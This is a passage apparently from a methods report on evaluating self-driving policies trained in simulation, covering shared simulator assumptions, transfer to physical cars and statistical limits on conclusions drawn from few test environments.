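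Success in the target simulator, by contrast, may reflect assumptions that both simulators share. Gigaflow's nuPlan and Waymax tests both used versions of IDM for the other cars. *SPACeR* (2025) names the difference between self-play driving and human driving as a main obstacle to using such policies on real roads. A policy trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Good scores among cars that follow a formula such as IDM are weak evidence that a policy can coordinate with human drivers.

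The report should list what the two simulators have in common, and the evaluator should look for a target environment that changes the most worrying of these shared features. Testing on a physical car removes the simulator's assumptions about motion and sensors, but a test track still leaves out ordinary traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested only in simulation and say that claims about the physical world will need further work on transfer. Uddin and colleagues also leave the move to real vehicles for future work.

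Testing on only a few targets also limits what a transfer test can show. The upper limit for a test with no catastrophes applies here, with targets in place of episodes. If the ranking holds in all of three randomly chosen targets, it could still reverse in up to 63% of the targets an evaluator might reasonably have chosen (95% confidence). With ten targets, the limit is 26%. Running more drives in each target does not lower these limits. The limits also assume a random sample, but researchers tend to choose targets that are freely available and easy to connect. The claim should therefore name the targets, as in "method B had fewer catastrophes than method A in MetaDrive and on nuPlan scenes". A single clear reversal disproves the broader claim that B is safer everywhere, provided the evaluator has ruled out chance and translation errors.
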